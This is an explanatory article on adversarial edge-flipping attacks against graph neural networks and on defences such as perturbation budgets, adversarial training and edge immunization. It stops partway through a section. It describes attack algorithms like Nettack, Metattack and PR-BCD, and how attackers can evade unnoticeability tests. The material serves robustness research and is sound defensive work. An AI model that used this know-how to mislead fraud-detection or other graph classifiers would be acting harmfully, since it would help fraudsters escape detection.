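# Defending graph neural networks against adversarial edge changes with perturbation budgets and randomised graph augmentation

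## How changed edges mislead a graph neural network

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes, such as people, scientific papers or atoms, and the edges that link them. A GNN predicts something about a node partly from the nodes around it, so it is useful wherever links carry information. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, surveys twelve fields that use GNNs, from drug discovery to fraud detection.

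Because of this dependence, an attacker who adds or removes a few edges near a node may change the model's prediction for that node without changing the node's own data. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) first demonstrated this in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, and researchers have been proposing defences ever since. These defences often use a *perturbation budget*, an assumed limit on how many edges the attacker changes, and *randomised graph augmentation*, in which the defender makes random changes to the graph so that the prediction depends less on any small set of edges.

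### Graphs and message passing

The adjacency matrix $A$ of a graph with $N$ nodes is an $N \times N$ table in which $A_{uv}$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $u$ and $v$, and 0 if not. The edges here have no direction, so $A$ is symmetric. A node's degree is the number of its neighbours. Each node also has a list of numbers, called its features, and these lists form the rows of a second matrix $X$. In a citation graph, where nodes are papers and edges are citations, the features usually mark which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in the paper. An *edge flip* adds an edge that was absent or deletes one that was present, which turns a 0 in $A$ into a 1 or the reverse.

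Most work on attacks concerns node classification, in which a model is given one large graph and the classes of a few nodes, and predicts the classes of the rest. In graph classification, the model gives one answer for a whole graph, such as whether a molecule inhibits bacterial growth. The survey *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018) reports that Dai and colleagues fooled both kinds of classifier by changing only the graph's structure.

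Nearly all GNNs work by message passing, a scheme that Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, distilled from at least eight earlier models. Every node $v$ starts with a vector $h_v$, which is its features. In each round it adds up messages from its neighbours $N(v)$ and then updates its own vector:

$$m_v = \sum_{w \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_w, e_{vw}), \qquad h_v \leftarrow U(h_v, m_v)$$

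Here $e_{vw}$ stands for any data on the edge, and training determines the functions $M$ and $U$. For graph classification, a "readout" function combines the final vectors of all nodes into one answer. After two rounds, a node's vector depends on everything within two steps of it, so an attacker can change the prediction for a node by flipping an edge that does not touch it.

The standard example, and the usual victim in attack experiments, is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. One GCN layer computes

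$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\hat{A}\, H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,(A + I)\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$$

The rows of $H^{(l)}$ are the node vectors going into layer $l$, with $H^{(0)} = X$. Adding the identity matrix $I$ links every node to itself, so it keeps some of its own information. $W^{(l)}$ holds the learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ contains each node's degree plus one, which I write as $\tilde{d}$.

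In $\hat{A}$, the link between $u$ and $v$ has the weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u \tilde{d}_v}$, and each node receives a weighted sum over itself and its neighbours. Kipf and Welling's model stacks two such layers and turns the output into class probabilities.

### The test graphs and what the edges add

Almost every experiment uses the same few citation graphs. The figures below for Cora, Citeseer and PubMed come from Kipf and Welling. Those for Cora-ML, a different extract of machine-learning papers, come from *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019), which kept only the graph's largest connected component.

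| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Average degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 4.0 |
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 7 | 5.7 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 2.8 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 4.5 |

Counts differ somewhat from paper to paper. Many attack papers use the largest connected component of Citeseer, which has only 2,110 nodes and 3,757 edges. All four graphs are small and sparse, and their sparseness affects how easily attacks on them succeed.

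On Cora, Kipf and Welling trained the GCN on 20 labelled papers per class, or 140 of the 2,708 nodes. It classified 81.5% of test papers correctly, compared with 55.1% for the same kind of network trained only on each paper's words. The edges help this much because papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. This tendency of linked nodes to share a class is called *homophily*. In a *heterophilous* graph, linked nodes mostly belong to different classes.

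These experiments used *transductive* learning, meaning that the graph used in training included the test papers but not their classes. In *inductive* learning, the model receives the test nodes only at prediction time, as when a customer opens an account after the bank has trained its model.

### An average that four edges can reverse

A stripped-down model shows why a few edges are enough. Let each node carry a single number, let the model take the plain average over a node and its neighbours, and let the sign of the average decide the class. The target node has two neighbours, and all three carry the value +1, so the average is 1. An attacker now links the target to $k$ nodes that carry −1. The average becomes

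$$\frac{3-k}{3+k}$$

One added edge lowers it to 0.5, two to 0.2 and three to zero. At $k = 4$ it is −1/7 and the predicted class flips, although the values of the target and its original neighbours have not changed.

With ten neighbours instead of two, the average is $(11-k)/(11+k)$. Four hostile edges leave it at 0.47, and the attacker needs twelve to turn it negative. For a node of degree $d$, the attacker needs $d + 2$ hostile edges, so the averages of low-degree nodes turn negative first. Deleting a friendly edge also lowers the numerator by one, but deletions alone cannot make the average negative, because the target keeps its own +1 even after losing all its neighbours.

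The GCN's weights change the count, because they give low-degree neighbours more say. Suppose each of the target's two genuine neighbours has three links, so that $\tilde{d} = 4$, and each hostile node has two links including the new one, so that $\tilde{d} = 3$. Apart from a positive factor, the target's sum is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{3+k}} + \frac{2}{\sqrt{4}} - \frac{k}{\sqrt{3}}$$

This is 0.29 at $k = 2$ and −0.32 at $k = 3$, so three edges now suffice. An attacker who picks hostile nodes with 24 links each needs seven. Günnemann, in *Graph Neural Networks*, reports that the 2018 attack also tends to link its target to low-degree nodes, with features unlike the target's, and suggests that the GCN's weighting is a likely reason it chooses nodes of low degree.

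### The attack as an optimisation problem

The general form of the attack is a search for the worst graph within reach. Write $f_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$, and $L$ for a loss that grows as the predictions the attacker cares about get worse. He looks for a changed matrix $A'$ that solves

$$\max_{A'} \; L\big(f_\theta(A', X)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta$$

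The sum counts edge flips, and $\Delta$ is the perturbation budget, which may apply to the whole graph or to each node separately. The budget is the defender's assumption about the attacker, and a real attacker could make more than $\Delta$ flips.

What happens to $\theta$ depends on when the attack comes. In an *evasion* attack the model has finished training, and its weights stay fixed while the graph changes. In a *poisoning* attack the change comes first and the model trains on the altered graph, so $\theta$ itself depends on $A'$:

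$$\theta = \arg\min_{\theta'} L_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta'}(A', X)\big)$$

In a poisoning attack, the attacker has to solve one optimisation problem nested inside another. Günnemann considers poisoning the more natural threat in the transductive setting, where there is no separate batch of future data to tamper with.

Even the evasion problem is too large to solve by trying every combination of edge changes. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, and there are roughly $5 \times 10^{30}$ ways to choose five of them to flip. Practical attacks use approximations, often treating edges as fractional so that they can follow gradients. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of safety, since a better search might have succeeded.

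### Nettack and Metattack

The 2018 attack, Nettack, targets one node at a time. It first trains a simplified GCN, without the nonlinear step, as a stand-in for the real model. It then repeatedly makes the permitted change that most favours a wrong class for the target, until the budget runs out. It can flip edges or change features, but a statistical test rejects any edge flip that would visibly distort the graph's degree distribution.

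Zügner and colleagues limited the number of changes for each target node to its degree plus two, and retrained the attacked model on the altered graph. On Cora-ML, the share of targets that a GCN classified correctly fell from 0.90 to 0.01. Adding random edges to nodes of other classes lowered it only to 0.61, so the choice of edges mattered a great deal. The changes also worked on models other than the stand-in, including one that learns from the graph without using node features.

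A budget of degree plus two is exactly enough to reverse the plain average above. With a budget that grows in this way, high-degree nodes had little protection. The GCN correctly classified 0.3% of targets with at most five neighbours and only 5% of those with more than a hundred. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, reran seven attacks with fixed budgets of one to five flips for every target. On undefended models, the misclassification rates for high-degree nodes were only 0.05 to 0.28, while low-degree nodes remained much more vulnerable. On Cora, a sparse graph, a single flip chosen by Nettack still made a GCN misclassify about 30% of the targets it had previously got right.

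Metattack, which Zügner and Günnemann published in 2019, is a poisoning attack designed to lower a model's accuracy across the whole graph. It tackles the nested problem directly by treating the graph as a setting of the training procedure and computing how each possible flip would change the loss after training. About 400 flips, equal to 5% of the edges in Cora-ML, raised the GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 24.5%. This is a far smaller loss of accuracy than Nettack causes, but it applies to all unlabelled nodes at once. On Citeseer, the same proportion of flips left the GCN less accurate than a simple classifier that ignores the graph.

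Zügner and Günnemann also found that most of the damage came from the weights learned in training. In a test with 25% of edges changed, a GCN trained on the clean graph was 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on the poisoned one. A GCN trained on the poisoned graph was only 52% accurate, even on the clean graph. A model can therefore predict accurately on a poisoned graph but perform badly if trained on it, which is a reason to test defences against evasion and poisoning separately.

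About 80% of Metattack's flips were insertions, and most of those joined nodes of different classes. Consistent with this pattern, *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) proves that effective structural attacks on homophilous graphs always reduce homophily. But an attack that reduces homophily is not necessarily effective. Zügner and Günnemann tested a baseline that uses every node's true class to delete random edges within classes and add random edges between classes, and it raised the error on Cora-ML only to 18.0%.

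On heterophilous graphs the theorem gives no such simple rule, because the direction of change depends on the degrees of the nodes involved. Nettack also performs poorly on these graphs. On Squirrel, a heterophilous test graph, Ngo and colleagues found that a single Nettack edge flip fooled a GCN on under 2% of targets. A newer attack, PR-BCD, fooled it on about 70% with the same budget, so Nettack's failure is weak evidence that the model is safe.

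### Who can change which edges

People have a motive to change edges in credit scoring, for example, where Günnemann notes that fraudsters disguise themselves by creating fake connections. Suppose a lender classifies accounts as honest or fraudulent using a graph whose edges connect accounts that have exchanged money. A fraudster can add edges cheaply by sending small payments from his own account to well-regarded ones. He can't delete an edge, because the bank keeps the record of past payments, and he can't create one between two other people's accounts. If he hijacks other people's accounts, he can add edges to those too, and may change the classification of an account he doesn't control.

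Such a fraudster is weaker than the attacker in most experiments, who sees the whole graph and can add or remove any edge, but how much weaker is less clear. When Nettack could alter only five neighbours of the target, and not the target itself, the GCN still classified 67% of targets correctly on Cora-ML, compared with 1% under the direct attack. Restricting the attacker's view of the graph protected the model less, as a direct attack computed from only 10% of the graph still did significant damage. A budget that counts all changes equally also ignores the difference between an edge the fraudster can add with a payment of pennies and one they cannot delete.

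Defenders can fix a budget, train the model on graphs attacked within it, and test the trained model against attacks of the same size. They can also change the graph at random during training, for example by dropping edges, so that the model relies less on any one edge. Or they can add randomness at prediction time by running the model on many randomly altered copies of the graph and taking a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, they can prove that no attack within a stated budget would change the result.

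## Deciding how many edge changes to defend against

If enough edges change, any model that uses them will change its predictions. A defender therefore has to decide how many changes the model should withstand. The defender also has to decide where the attacker may make them, because 400 changes around one node affect it much more than 400 changes spread over the whole graph.

### Ways to write a budget

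A global budget limits the number of edge flips across the whole graph, and researchers usually state it as a percentage of the edges. Cora-ML has 7,981 edges, so a 5% budget allows 399 flips. Each flip affects two nodes, so an attacker could change the neighbourhoods of up to 798 nodes, or 28% of the graph, by one edge each. The attacker could instead link a single node to 399 others, about 70 times the average degree. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, consider such budgets unrealistic for this reason. They give 5% of Cora-ML as 798 changes, apparently because they count each edge twice, once for each of its entries in the adjacency matrix. Budgets from different papers are comparable only if the papers count edges the same way.

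An attacker who wants to lower accuracy across the whole graph will concentrate edge changes on certain nodes. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) showed in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* that, under simplifying assumptions, the best strategy is to attack correctly classified nodes near the decision boundary and to stop attacking each one once the model misclassifies it. Changing a small percentage of the graph's edges can therefore still mean a large change for the targeted nodes.

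A local budget limits the flips at each node. Günnemann combines it with a global one, so that besides keeping to $\Delta$ flips overall, the altered graph $A'$ has to satisfy

$$\sum_{u} |A_{uv}-A'_{uv}| \le \Delta_v \;\text{ for every node } v$$

A new edge counts against the local budgets of both nodes it connects, so an attacker can't link dozens of targets to the same low-degree node.

The local limit can be a fixed number or depend on the node's degree. A limit of 100% of degree allows two flips at a node with two neighbours and 20 at a node with 20. An attacker can then remove all of either node's neighbours or add an equal number of hostile ones. In the plain-average model of the previous section, reversing a prediction at a node of degree $d$ takes $d+2$ hostile edges, so both nodes keep their predictions.

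| Budget | Flips at a node with 2 neighbours | Flips at a node with 20 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the edges in Cora-ML, no local limit | 399 | 399 |
| Fixed local limit of 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 50% of degree | 1 | 10 |
| 100% of degree | 2 | 20 |
| Degree plus two | 4 | 22 |
| Degree minus six, never below zero | 0 | 14 |

The last rule, from *Adversarial Immunization for Certifiable Robustness on Graphs* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2020), allows no flips at a node of average degree on Cora-ML, although the attacker may still change that node's prediction by flipping edges of better-connected nodes nearby. Some attacks limit only how much a node's degree may grow, as a fraction of its original degree. *EvA* (2025) points out that without such a limit, an attack can more than double a node's degree while staying within its global budget.

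All these rules treat additions and deletions alike. A defender can instead set a separate limit for each, as the voting guarantees in a later section do. For the fraudster who can send payments but can't erase the bank's records, the limit on deletions is zero. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) adds to the global and local budgets a list of "fragile" edges, the only ones the attacker can change. In the bank's case, the list would contain every pair that includes an account the fraudster controls.

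Where the attacker can make both kinds of change but finds one harder, the defender can give each a cost. With $n_+$ added edges at cost $c_+$ and $n_-$ deleted edges at cost $c_-$, the budget becomes

$$c_+ n_+ + c_- n_- \le \varepsilon$$

If an addition costs 1, a deletion costs 4 and $\varepsilon$ is 8, the attacker can make eight additions, two deletions, or four additions and one deletion. An infinite cost forbids a change. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) uses these costs to define a graph edit distance, the lowest total cost of turning one graph into another when the numbering of the nodes doesn't matter.

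The edit distance ignores how nodes are numbered because the numbering is arbitrary. Renumbering them can change many entries of the adjacency matrix while leaving the graph the same. Computing the edit distance between two large graphs is intractable in general, but a defender rarely has to do it. Renumbering the nodes in an ordinary GNN's input only reorders its outputs in the same way, and Schuchardt and colleagues proved that for such a model, any guarantee for a given number of edge flips also holds for the same edit distance.

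### When a budget is too large

An adversarial change should fool the model without changing the correct answer. People can check this by looking at an altered photograph, but not by looking at an altered graph. If an attacker replaces all of a paper's citations, the new graph may give good reason to assign the paper to a different field.

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, measured how often this happens by generating graphs from rules they had chosen. Each graph had 1,000 nodes, assigned at random to two classes with equal probability. A node's features came from a normal distribution around the mean of its class. Two nodes were linked with probability 0.63% if they shared a class and 0.15% if not, which gives a node about three neighbours of its own class and fewer than one of the other, much as in Cora. The parameter $K$ set the distance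 between the two class means, in standard deviations. For each value of $K$, they generated ten graphs and tested 1,000 new nodes on each, adding them one at a time.

Knowing the rules, they could compute a new node's most likely class from its features, its edges and the classes of the other nodes. No classifier with the same information can do better on average. The calculation amounts to adding up evidence. If the features of class 1 centre on $\mu$ and those of class 0 on $-\mu$, a node with features $x$, $n_1$ neighbours in class 1 and $n_0$ in class 0 has

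$$\log \frac{P(\text{class 1})}{P(\text{class 0})} \approx 2\mu \cdot x + (n_1 - n_0)\log\frac{0.63}{0.15}$$

apart from a small term for absent edges. Each neighbour is worth $\log 4.2 \approx 1.435$. At $K=1$, the features of a class 1 node contribute only 0.5 on average. If such a node has three neighbours of its own class and one of the other, its total is 3.37. Two hostile edges reduce that to 0.50, and a third brings it to −0.94. Class 0 is now the better guess, so a model that still answers "class 1" has stopped making good use of the evidence.

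Gosch and colleagues linked each test node to a given number of nodes from the other class and counted how often the most likely class changed:

| Edges added to the test node | $K=1$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| Equal to its degree | 55.4% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Degree plus two | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

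The columns differ because the features reveal different amounts about a node's class. The best possible classifier using only features is right 68.4% of the time at $K=1$ and 99.3% at $K=5$. Where edges matter most, the degree-plus-two budget that Zügner and colleagues used for Nettack is large enough to change the most likely class of nearly every node.

Gosch and colleagues call a model *over-robust* at a node if it keeps its original answer after the most likely class has changed. To measure this, they compared two scores. The usual score $R(f)$ is the number of changes a prediction survives, divided by the node's degree and averaged over the test nodes. The second score, $R(f,g)$, stops counting once the best possible classifier $g$ would change its answer. The over-robust share is

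$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}$$

With a budget equal to each node's degree and $K=0.5$, over-robustness made up 11.4% of a GCN's measured robustness under Nettack. It made up 30.3% under a deliberately weak attack that adds edges to nodes of the other class whose features most resemble the target's. A network that ignores edges gets a perfect score by the usual measure, as does a model that predicts the same class for every node.

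Under strong attacks, the usual score ranked models in the same order as the corrected one, but under weak attacks the two rankings could differ greatly. Gosch and colleagues reduced over-robustness from 30.3% to 20.9%, without lowering test accuracy, by combining the GCN with label propagation, which spreads the known classes along the edges. They also proved that the best possible classifier of a newly added node is fully robust by their corrected standard, so in principle a defender need not trade accuracy for robustness. The proof doesn't show that training a GNN will find such a classifier.

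Nobody knows the rules that generate real graphs, so the evidence for them is weaker. On Cora-ML, the typical GCN prediction for a paper with a single neighbour stayed the same under more than ten adversarial edge changes. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most stable of these predictions are over-robust, but they can't measure this directly.

Their definition also needs care when an attacker changes the edges. A fraudster who sends money to 20 honest shops is still a fraudster. In the synthetic graphs, the most likely class is calculated as if all edges formed honestly. When it changes, the edges and features no longer indicate the true class, but the true class may be the same. Training a model to keep its answer even then may teach it to ignore edges, which added 26 percentage points of accuracy on Cora. The defender would do better to look for other evidence about the account, or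 to stop the fraudster from adding so many edges.

### Tests for changes that nobody would notice

Some researchers add a second condition to the budget: the altered graph must look like the original. Nettack's version of this test concerns degrees. In many real networks, the share of nodes with degree $d$ falls off roughly as $d^{-\alpha}$. The test fits this curve to the original degrees, to the altered degrees and to both sets pooled, and computes how well each curve fits as a log-likelihood $l$. It then compares them:

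$$\Lambda = 2\,\big[\,l_{\text{original}} + l_{\text{altered}} - l_{\text{pooled}}\,\big]$$

A large $\Lambda$ means that two separate curves fit much better than one. Nettack rejects any edge flip that would bring $\Lambda$ to about 0.004 or more. Although 95% of pairs of graphs drawn independently from the same curve would fail this test, an altered graph can pass far more easily because it shares nearly all its edges with the original.

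The degree distribution also has little to do with what the edges reveal about a node's class. In a counterexample from Gosch and colleagues, one edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ of class 0 and another joins $u$ and $v$ of class 1. Replacing these edges with one from $i$ to $v$ and one from $u$ to $j$ preserves all four degrees, but both edges now run between classes. Repeating the swap can make a homophilous graph heterophilous without changing $\Lambda$. It can also leave unchanged the measure in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020), which tracks whether nodes tend to link to others of similar degree, if the attacker chooses pairs of edges whose ends match in degree.

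Other tests compare clustering (how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other) or the similarity between nodes and their neighbours. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, tried to evade four such tests on Cora. They had an existing attack propose four times as many edges as the budget allowed, then added the ones that disturbed the test least. This reduced the test scores by 64% to 100% and weakened the attack's effect on accuracy by at most two percentage points. When they chose edges only to avoid detection, the scores remained near zero until the added edges reached 5–12% of the original number. None of the four tests reached statistical significance when the added edges were below 10% of the original number, which is more than 500 edges.

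Jo and colleagues propose a stricter measure, in which a neural network learns to score how suspicious each edge looks. It detects attacks when only 2% of edges are hostile, and it is harder to evade than the older tests. But it constrains only attackers who want to avoid detection. It also compares the altered graph with the original, and a defender who has both can simply list the edges that changed. The defender must still work out which changes are hostile, and in a growing network most of them will be legitimate.

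### Limits that an operator can enforce

Setting a budget doesn't stop anyone from adding edges, but the system's operator can, by restricting how people create edges or controlling which edges reach the model.

A rate limit on new links can be used to calculate a budget. If each account can create at most $m$ new links a week, and the bank reclassifies accounts every $T$ weeks, an attacker with $s$ accounts can add at most $smT$ edges between reclassifications. For example, an attacker with three accounts, a limit of five links a week and two weeks between reclassifications can add at most 30 edges. The limit fails if the attacker can easily open new accounts, because $s$ then has no upper bound.

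A fee on new links limits how many an attacker can afford to add. Schuchardt and colleagues provide indirect support for this approach. They proved robustness guarantees for a GCN on Cora-ML under different edit-distance costs for adding and deleting edges. When additions cost more, the model provably kept more of its correct predictions against an attacker with the same total budget, while the cost of deletions made almost no difference. Their guarantees came from a voting scheme that randomly deletes edges far more often than it adds them, which may explain part of this difference. The costs were also only parameters in a calculation, so the experiment doesn't show how real attackers would respond to a fee.

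Verification helps where a link needs the other party's consent, as a friendship on a social network does. An attacker who wants links to well-regarded accounts has to persuade their owners. If one in 20 accepts, the 30 requests that the rate limit allows will produce one or two links. Payments and citations usually don't need consent, and an attacker who has hijacked an account can accept requests on its behalf. Securing a target's own links does not make it safe either, because Nettack can still attack it through its neighbours.

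Tao and colleagues studied a more selective measure, *adversarial immunization*, which protects a small number of chosen node pairs from change. A protected pair that has an edge keeps it, and a protected pair without one can't gain one. They worked with a model called π-PPNP, which first computes class scores $H$ for each node from its features alone. It then averages those scores with weights $\pi_{tv}$, which depend on how often a random walk that starts at node $t$ and keeps returning there visits node $v$. The margin of class $y$ over a rival class $k$ at node $t$ is

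$$m_{y,k}(t) = \sum_v \pi_{tv}\,(H_{vy} - H_{vk})$$

An edge flip changes the weights $\pi_{tv}$ but not $H$, so we can compute the smallest margin that any permitted attack can produce. If this margin is positive against every rival class, the node has a certificate.

The immunization algorithm starts from the worst-case attack. It estimates how much protecting each node pair would raise the total margin across all nodes, then protects the pair with the largest effect. It repeats this until it has protected as many pairs as allowed. On a small social network of karate club members, protecting three edges gave nine more nodes a certificate.

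In the main experiments, the attacker could at first only delete edges. Protecting 5% of the edges raised the share of certified nodes by 12% on Citeseer, 42% on Cora-ML and 65% on a graph of about 3,000 Reddit posts. The obvious choice of protecting links between nodes with similar features worked less well than protecting edges at random. The algorithm mostly selected edges that many shortest paths run through.

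Additions were harder to defend against. When the attacker could also add edges, Tao and colleagues protected 1% of all node pairs, which on Cora-ML is about five times the number of edges. The certified share on that graph rose from 13% to 26%.

Under Metattack with a budget of 20% of the edges, protecting 5% of the edges raised accuracy on Cora-ML from 77.5% to 81.5%, close to the 83.7% on the clean graph. Retraining the model for robustness instead gave at most 73.4% and also lowered clean accuracy, which immunization leaves unchanged.

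These results probably overstate how well the method works. The algorithm computes the worst-case attack once, before protecting any node pairs, and then cancels the attacker's changes to the pairs it protects. An attacker who knew which pairs were protected would change other pairs instead. The method also applies only to models like π-PPNP and is too slow for large graphs. A follow-up, *Graph Adversarial Immunization for Certifiable Robustness* (2023), extends the protection from node pairs to whole nodes but leaves immunization for voting-based guarantees to future work.

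In all these experiments, protection is a rule in the code. A bank could do something similar by leaving any new edge between two protected accounts out of its model's graph, even if the payment itself goes through. However, the model would then also miss legitimate changes between those accounts.

### Working out a budget from what the attacker can do

Researchers often derive budgets from the graph rather than from the attacker. In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024), for example, the attackers add new nodes, and the number of edges they may use depends on the average degrees of the targets and of the whole graph. This makes experiments comparable, but a bank can't use it to estimate how many edges a fraudster could change. Bahi notes that real attackers may not be able to rewire a graph as freely as many attacks assume. A defender can instead start from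 what the attacker is able to change, as in this invented example of a fraudster who has one account of his own and has hijacked two more.

1. List the edges he can change. He can add payments to or from any of the three accounts, and he can't delete any. The deletion limit is zero.
2. Apply the enforced limits. The bank allows five new payees a week and reclassifies accounts every two weeks, so each account can add ten links. His own account can also receive one payment from each hijacked account, which gives it a local budget of 12 additions.
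3. Apply the costs. If each link costs him £2 and the fraud is worth £50, he will pay for at most 25 links. The rate limit alone would allow 30, so the global budget is 25.
4. Compare the local budget with the genuine evidence. In the plain-average model, 12 hostile edges outweigh up to ten genuine neighbours. At accounts with ten links or fewer, the edges may no longer reveal the true class.
5. If too many accounts fall below that line, tighten the limits. With two new payees a week instead of five, his account can gain only six links, and the line drops from ten genuine neighbours to four.
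6. Test the model at several budgets around the result, because the number of hijacked accounts and the value of the fraud are guesses.

The fraudster could still add 12 edges if the assumed budget were lowered at step 5 instead. The defence would look better only because it was tested against fewer flips.

The same approach works without an attacker. Günnemann gives the example of gene interaction networks, which often contain spurious edges because of how researchers construct them. The budget can then come from the measurement error rate. If about one recorded edge in 20 is false, a biologist would want predictions that hold up when 5% of the edges are removed. The biologist can check separately how many real edges the measurements tend to miss.

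## Training on attacked graphs within the budget

In adversarial training, the defender repeatedly attacks the training graph and trains the model on the result. The defender needs new attacks throughout training, because one that works early on may fail once the weights change. This defends against evasion but doesn't repair a training graph that someone has already poisoned.

The objective combines the attacker's problem with the defender's:

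$$\min_\theta \; \max_{A' \in \mathcal{B}(A)} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(A', X)_i,\, y_i\big)$$

$\mathcal{B}(A)$ is the set of all graphs within the budget, $y_i$ is the class of labelled node $i$, and $\ell$ is the loss at that node. The inner maximisation searches for the permitted graph that gives the current model the highest loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that graph. Nobody can solve either part exactly for a GNN, so the defender alternates between a short attack on the current model and a weight update on the attacked graph.

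### Projected gradient descent on edges

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced a gradient-based version of this procedure in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*. Its attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), has four steps and repeats the second and third many times.

1. **Relax.** Give every pair of nodes a number $s_{uv}$ between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the pair alone and 1 flips it. A value of 0.3 adds an edge of weight 0.3 where there was none, or reduces an existing edge's weight to 0.7.
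2. **Ascend.** Compute how the loss changes with each $s_{uv}$, and move all of them a little in the direction that raises it.
3. **Project.** Return to the nearest values that lie between 0 and 1 and sum to at most $\Delta$. If clipping the values to that range leaves the sum too high, subtract the same amount $\mu$ from all of them before clipping.
4. **Sample.** Treat the final values as probabilities and draw 20 sets of flips. Discard any set that exceeds the budget and keep the most damaging of the rest.

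Suppose the budget is two flips and a gradient step has left four candidate pairs at 1.3, 0.8, 0.4 and −0.2. Clipping gives 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, which sum to 2.2. Subtracting $\mu = 0.1$ before clipping gives 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, which sum to 2. If these were the final values, a draw would contain only the first two flips with probability 0.49. It would contain three flips with probability 0.21, and the attack would then discard it.

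Xu and colleagues trained a GCN on attacked versions of the Cora graph, with a budget of 5% of the edges. Under a PGD attack of the same size, its error rate was 22.0%, compared with 28.0% for an ordinary GCN. The error rate on the clean graph hardly changed.

### Choosing what the attack maximises

They trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is $-\log p$ for a node whose true class has predicted probability $p$. Geisler and colleagues showed that it is a poor guide for attacks on many nodes at once, because it keeps rewarding further damage to nodes the model already gets wrong. They proposed the *tanh margin* instead:

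$$\tanh\Big(\max_{c \ne y} z_c - z_y\Big)$$

where $z_c$ is the model's raw score for class $c$ and $y$ is the true class. With two classes, the gradients of the two losses with respect to the difference in scores are easy to compare:

| Probability of the true class | Cross-entropy gradient | Tanh-margin gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (correct) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 (on the boundary) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
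| 0.01 (badly wrong) | 0.99 | 0.0004 |

An attack using cross-entropy mostly targets nodes that are already misclassified. On PubMed, a greedy attack reduced accuracy twice as much when Geisler and colleagues left these nodes out of the cross-entropy. This change hardly helped projected gradient descent (PGD). Once a node was misclassified, it no longer contributed to the gradient, so the projection step could shrink the weights of the edge flips that had caused the error, and the node could be classified correctly again. The tanh margin loss avoids this by continuing to push misclassified nodes slightly past the decision boundary.

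### Attacking larger graphs in blocks

PGD needs a gradient for every pair of nodes, including the vast majority that have no edge, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. At four bytes per entry, a full adjacency matrix takes 36 MB for Cora-ML and 1.56 GB for PubMed. For OGB-arXiv, a citation graph of 169,000 papers, it takes 115 GB, although a list of the edges needs only 23 MB. The attack needs several times as much memory as the matrix, about 20 GB on PubMed.

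Geisler and colleagues' attack, projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), works on one random block of node pairs at a time. It computes gradients for those pairs only, then updates and projects their values as PGD does. It then replaces the pairs whose values have fallen to zero with new random ones, or replaces the lowest half of the block if more than half is still above zero. This keeps useful flips in the block while the attack tries new candidates. After a set number of rounds, it stops replacing pairs, fine-tunes the remaining values and samples a discrete graph.

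The attack's memory use now depends on the block size. A block of 500,000 node pairs covers about an eighth of the possible pairs in Cora-ML but only 0.3% of those in PubMed. On small graphs, PR-BCD did about as much damage as PGD over a wide range of block sizes. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, though running the attack for longer helped compensate for small blocks.

### Models that remember the clean graph

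Xu and colleagues tested their model transductively, so the clean graph they trained on already contained the test nodes. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch and colleagues showed that this makes the test almost meaningless for evasion attacks. A model could store the clean graph during training and use it for every prediction, ignoring the graph it receives. Attacks would then have no effect, and the model would lose no accuracy on the clean graph. Gosch and colleagues proved that this is an optimal solution to the transductive min-max problem if the underlying model has the lowest possible clean error. It would be useless in a real system, where the graph also changes for legitimate reasons.

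Trained models can do something similar through *self-training*. The defender first trains an ordinary model, uses it to predict the classes of all unlabelled nodes, and then trains a second model on those predictions as if they were true labels. In the transductive setting, the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, so the second model learns the first model's clean-graph predictions for them. Gosch and colleagues found that self-training accounted for most of the robustness Xu and colleagues had attributed to adversarial training. Without self-training, adversarial training sometimes made a GCN less robust.

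They also produced an extreme case with GPRGNN, a model that first computes class scores $H$ from each node's features and then combines them over the graph:

$$\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{10} \gamma_k\, \hat{A}^k H\Big)$$

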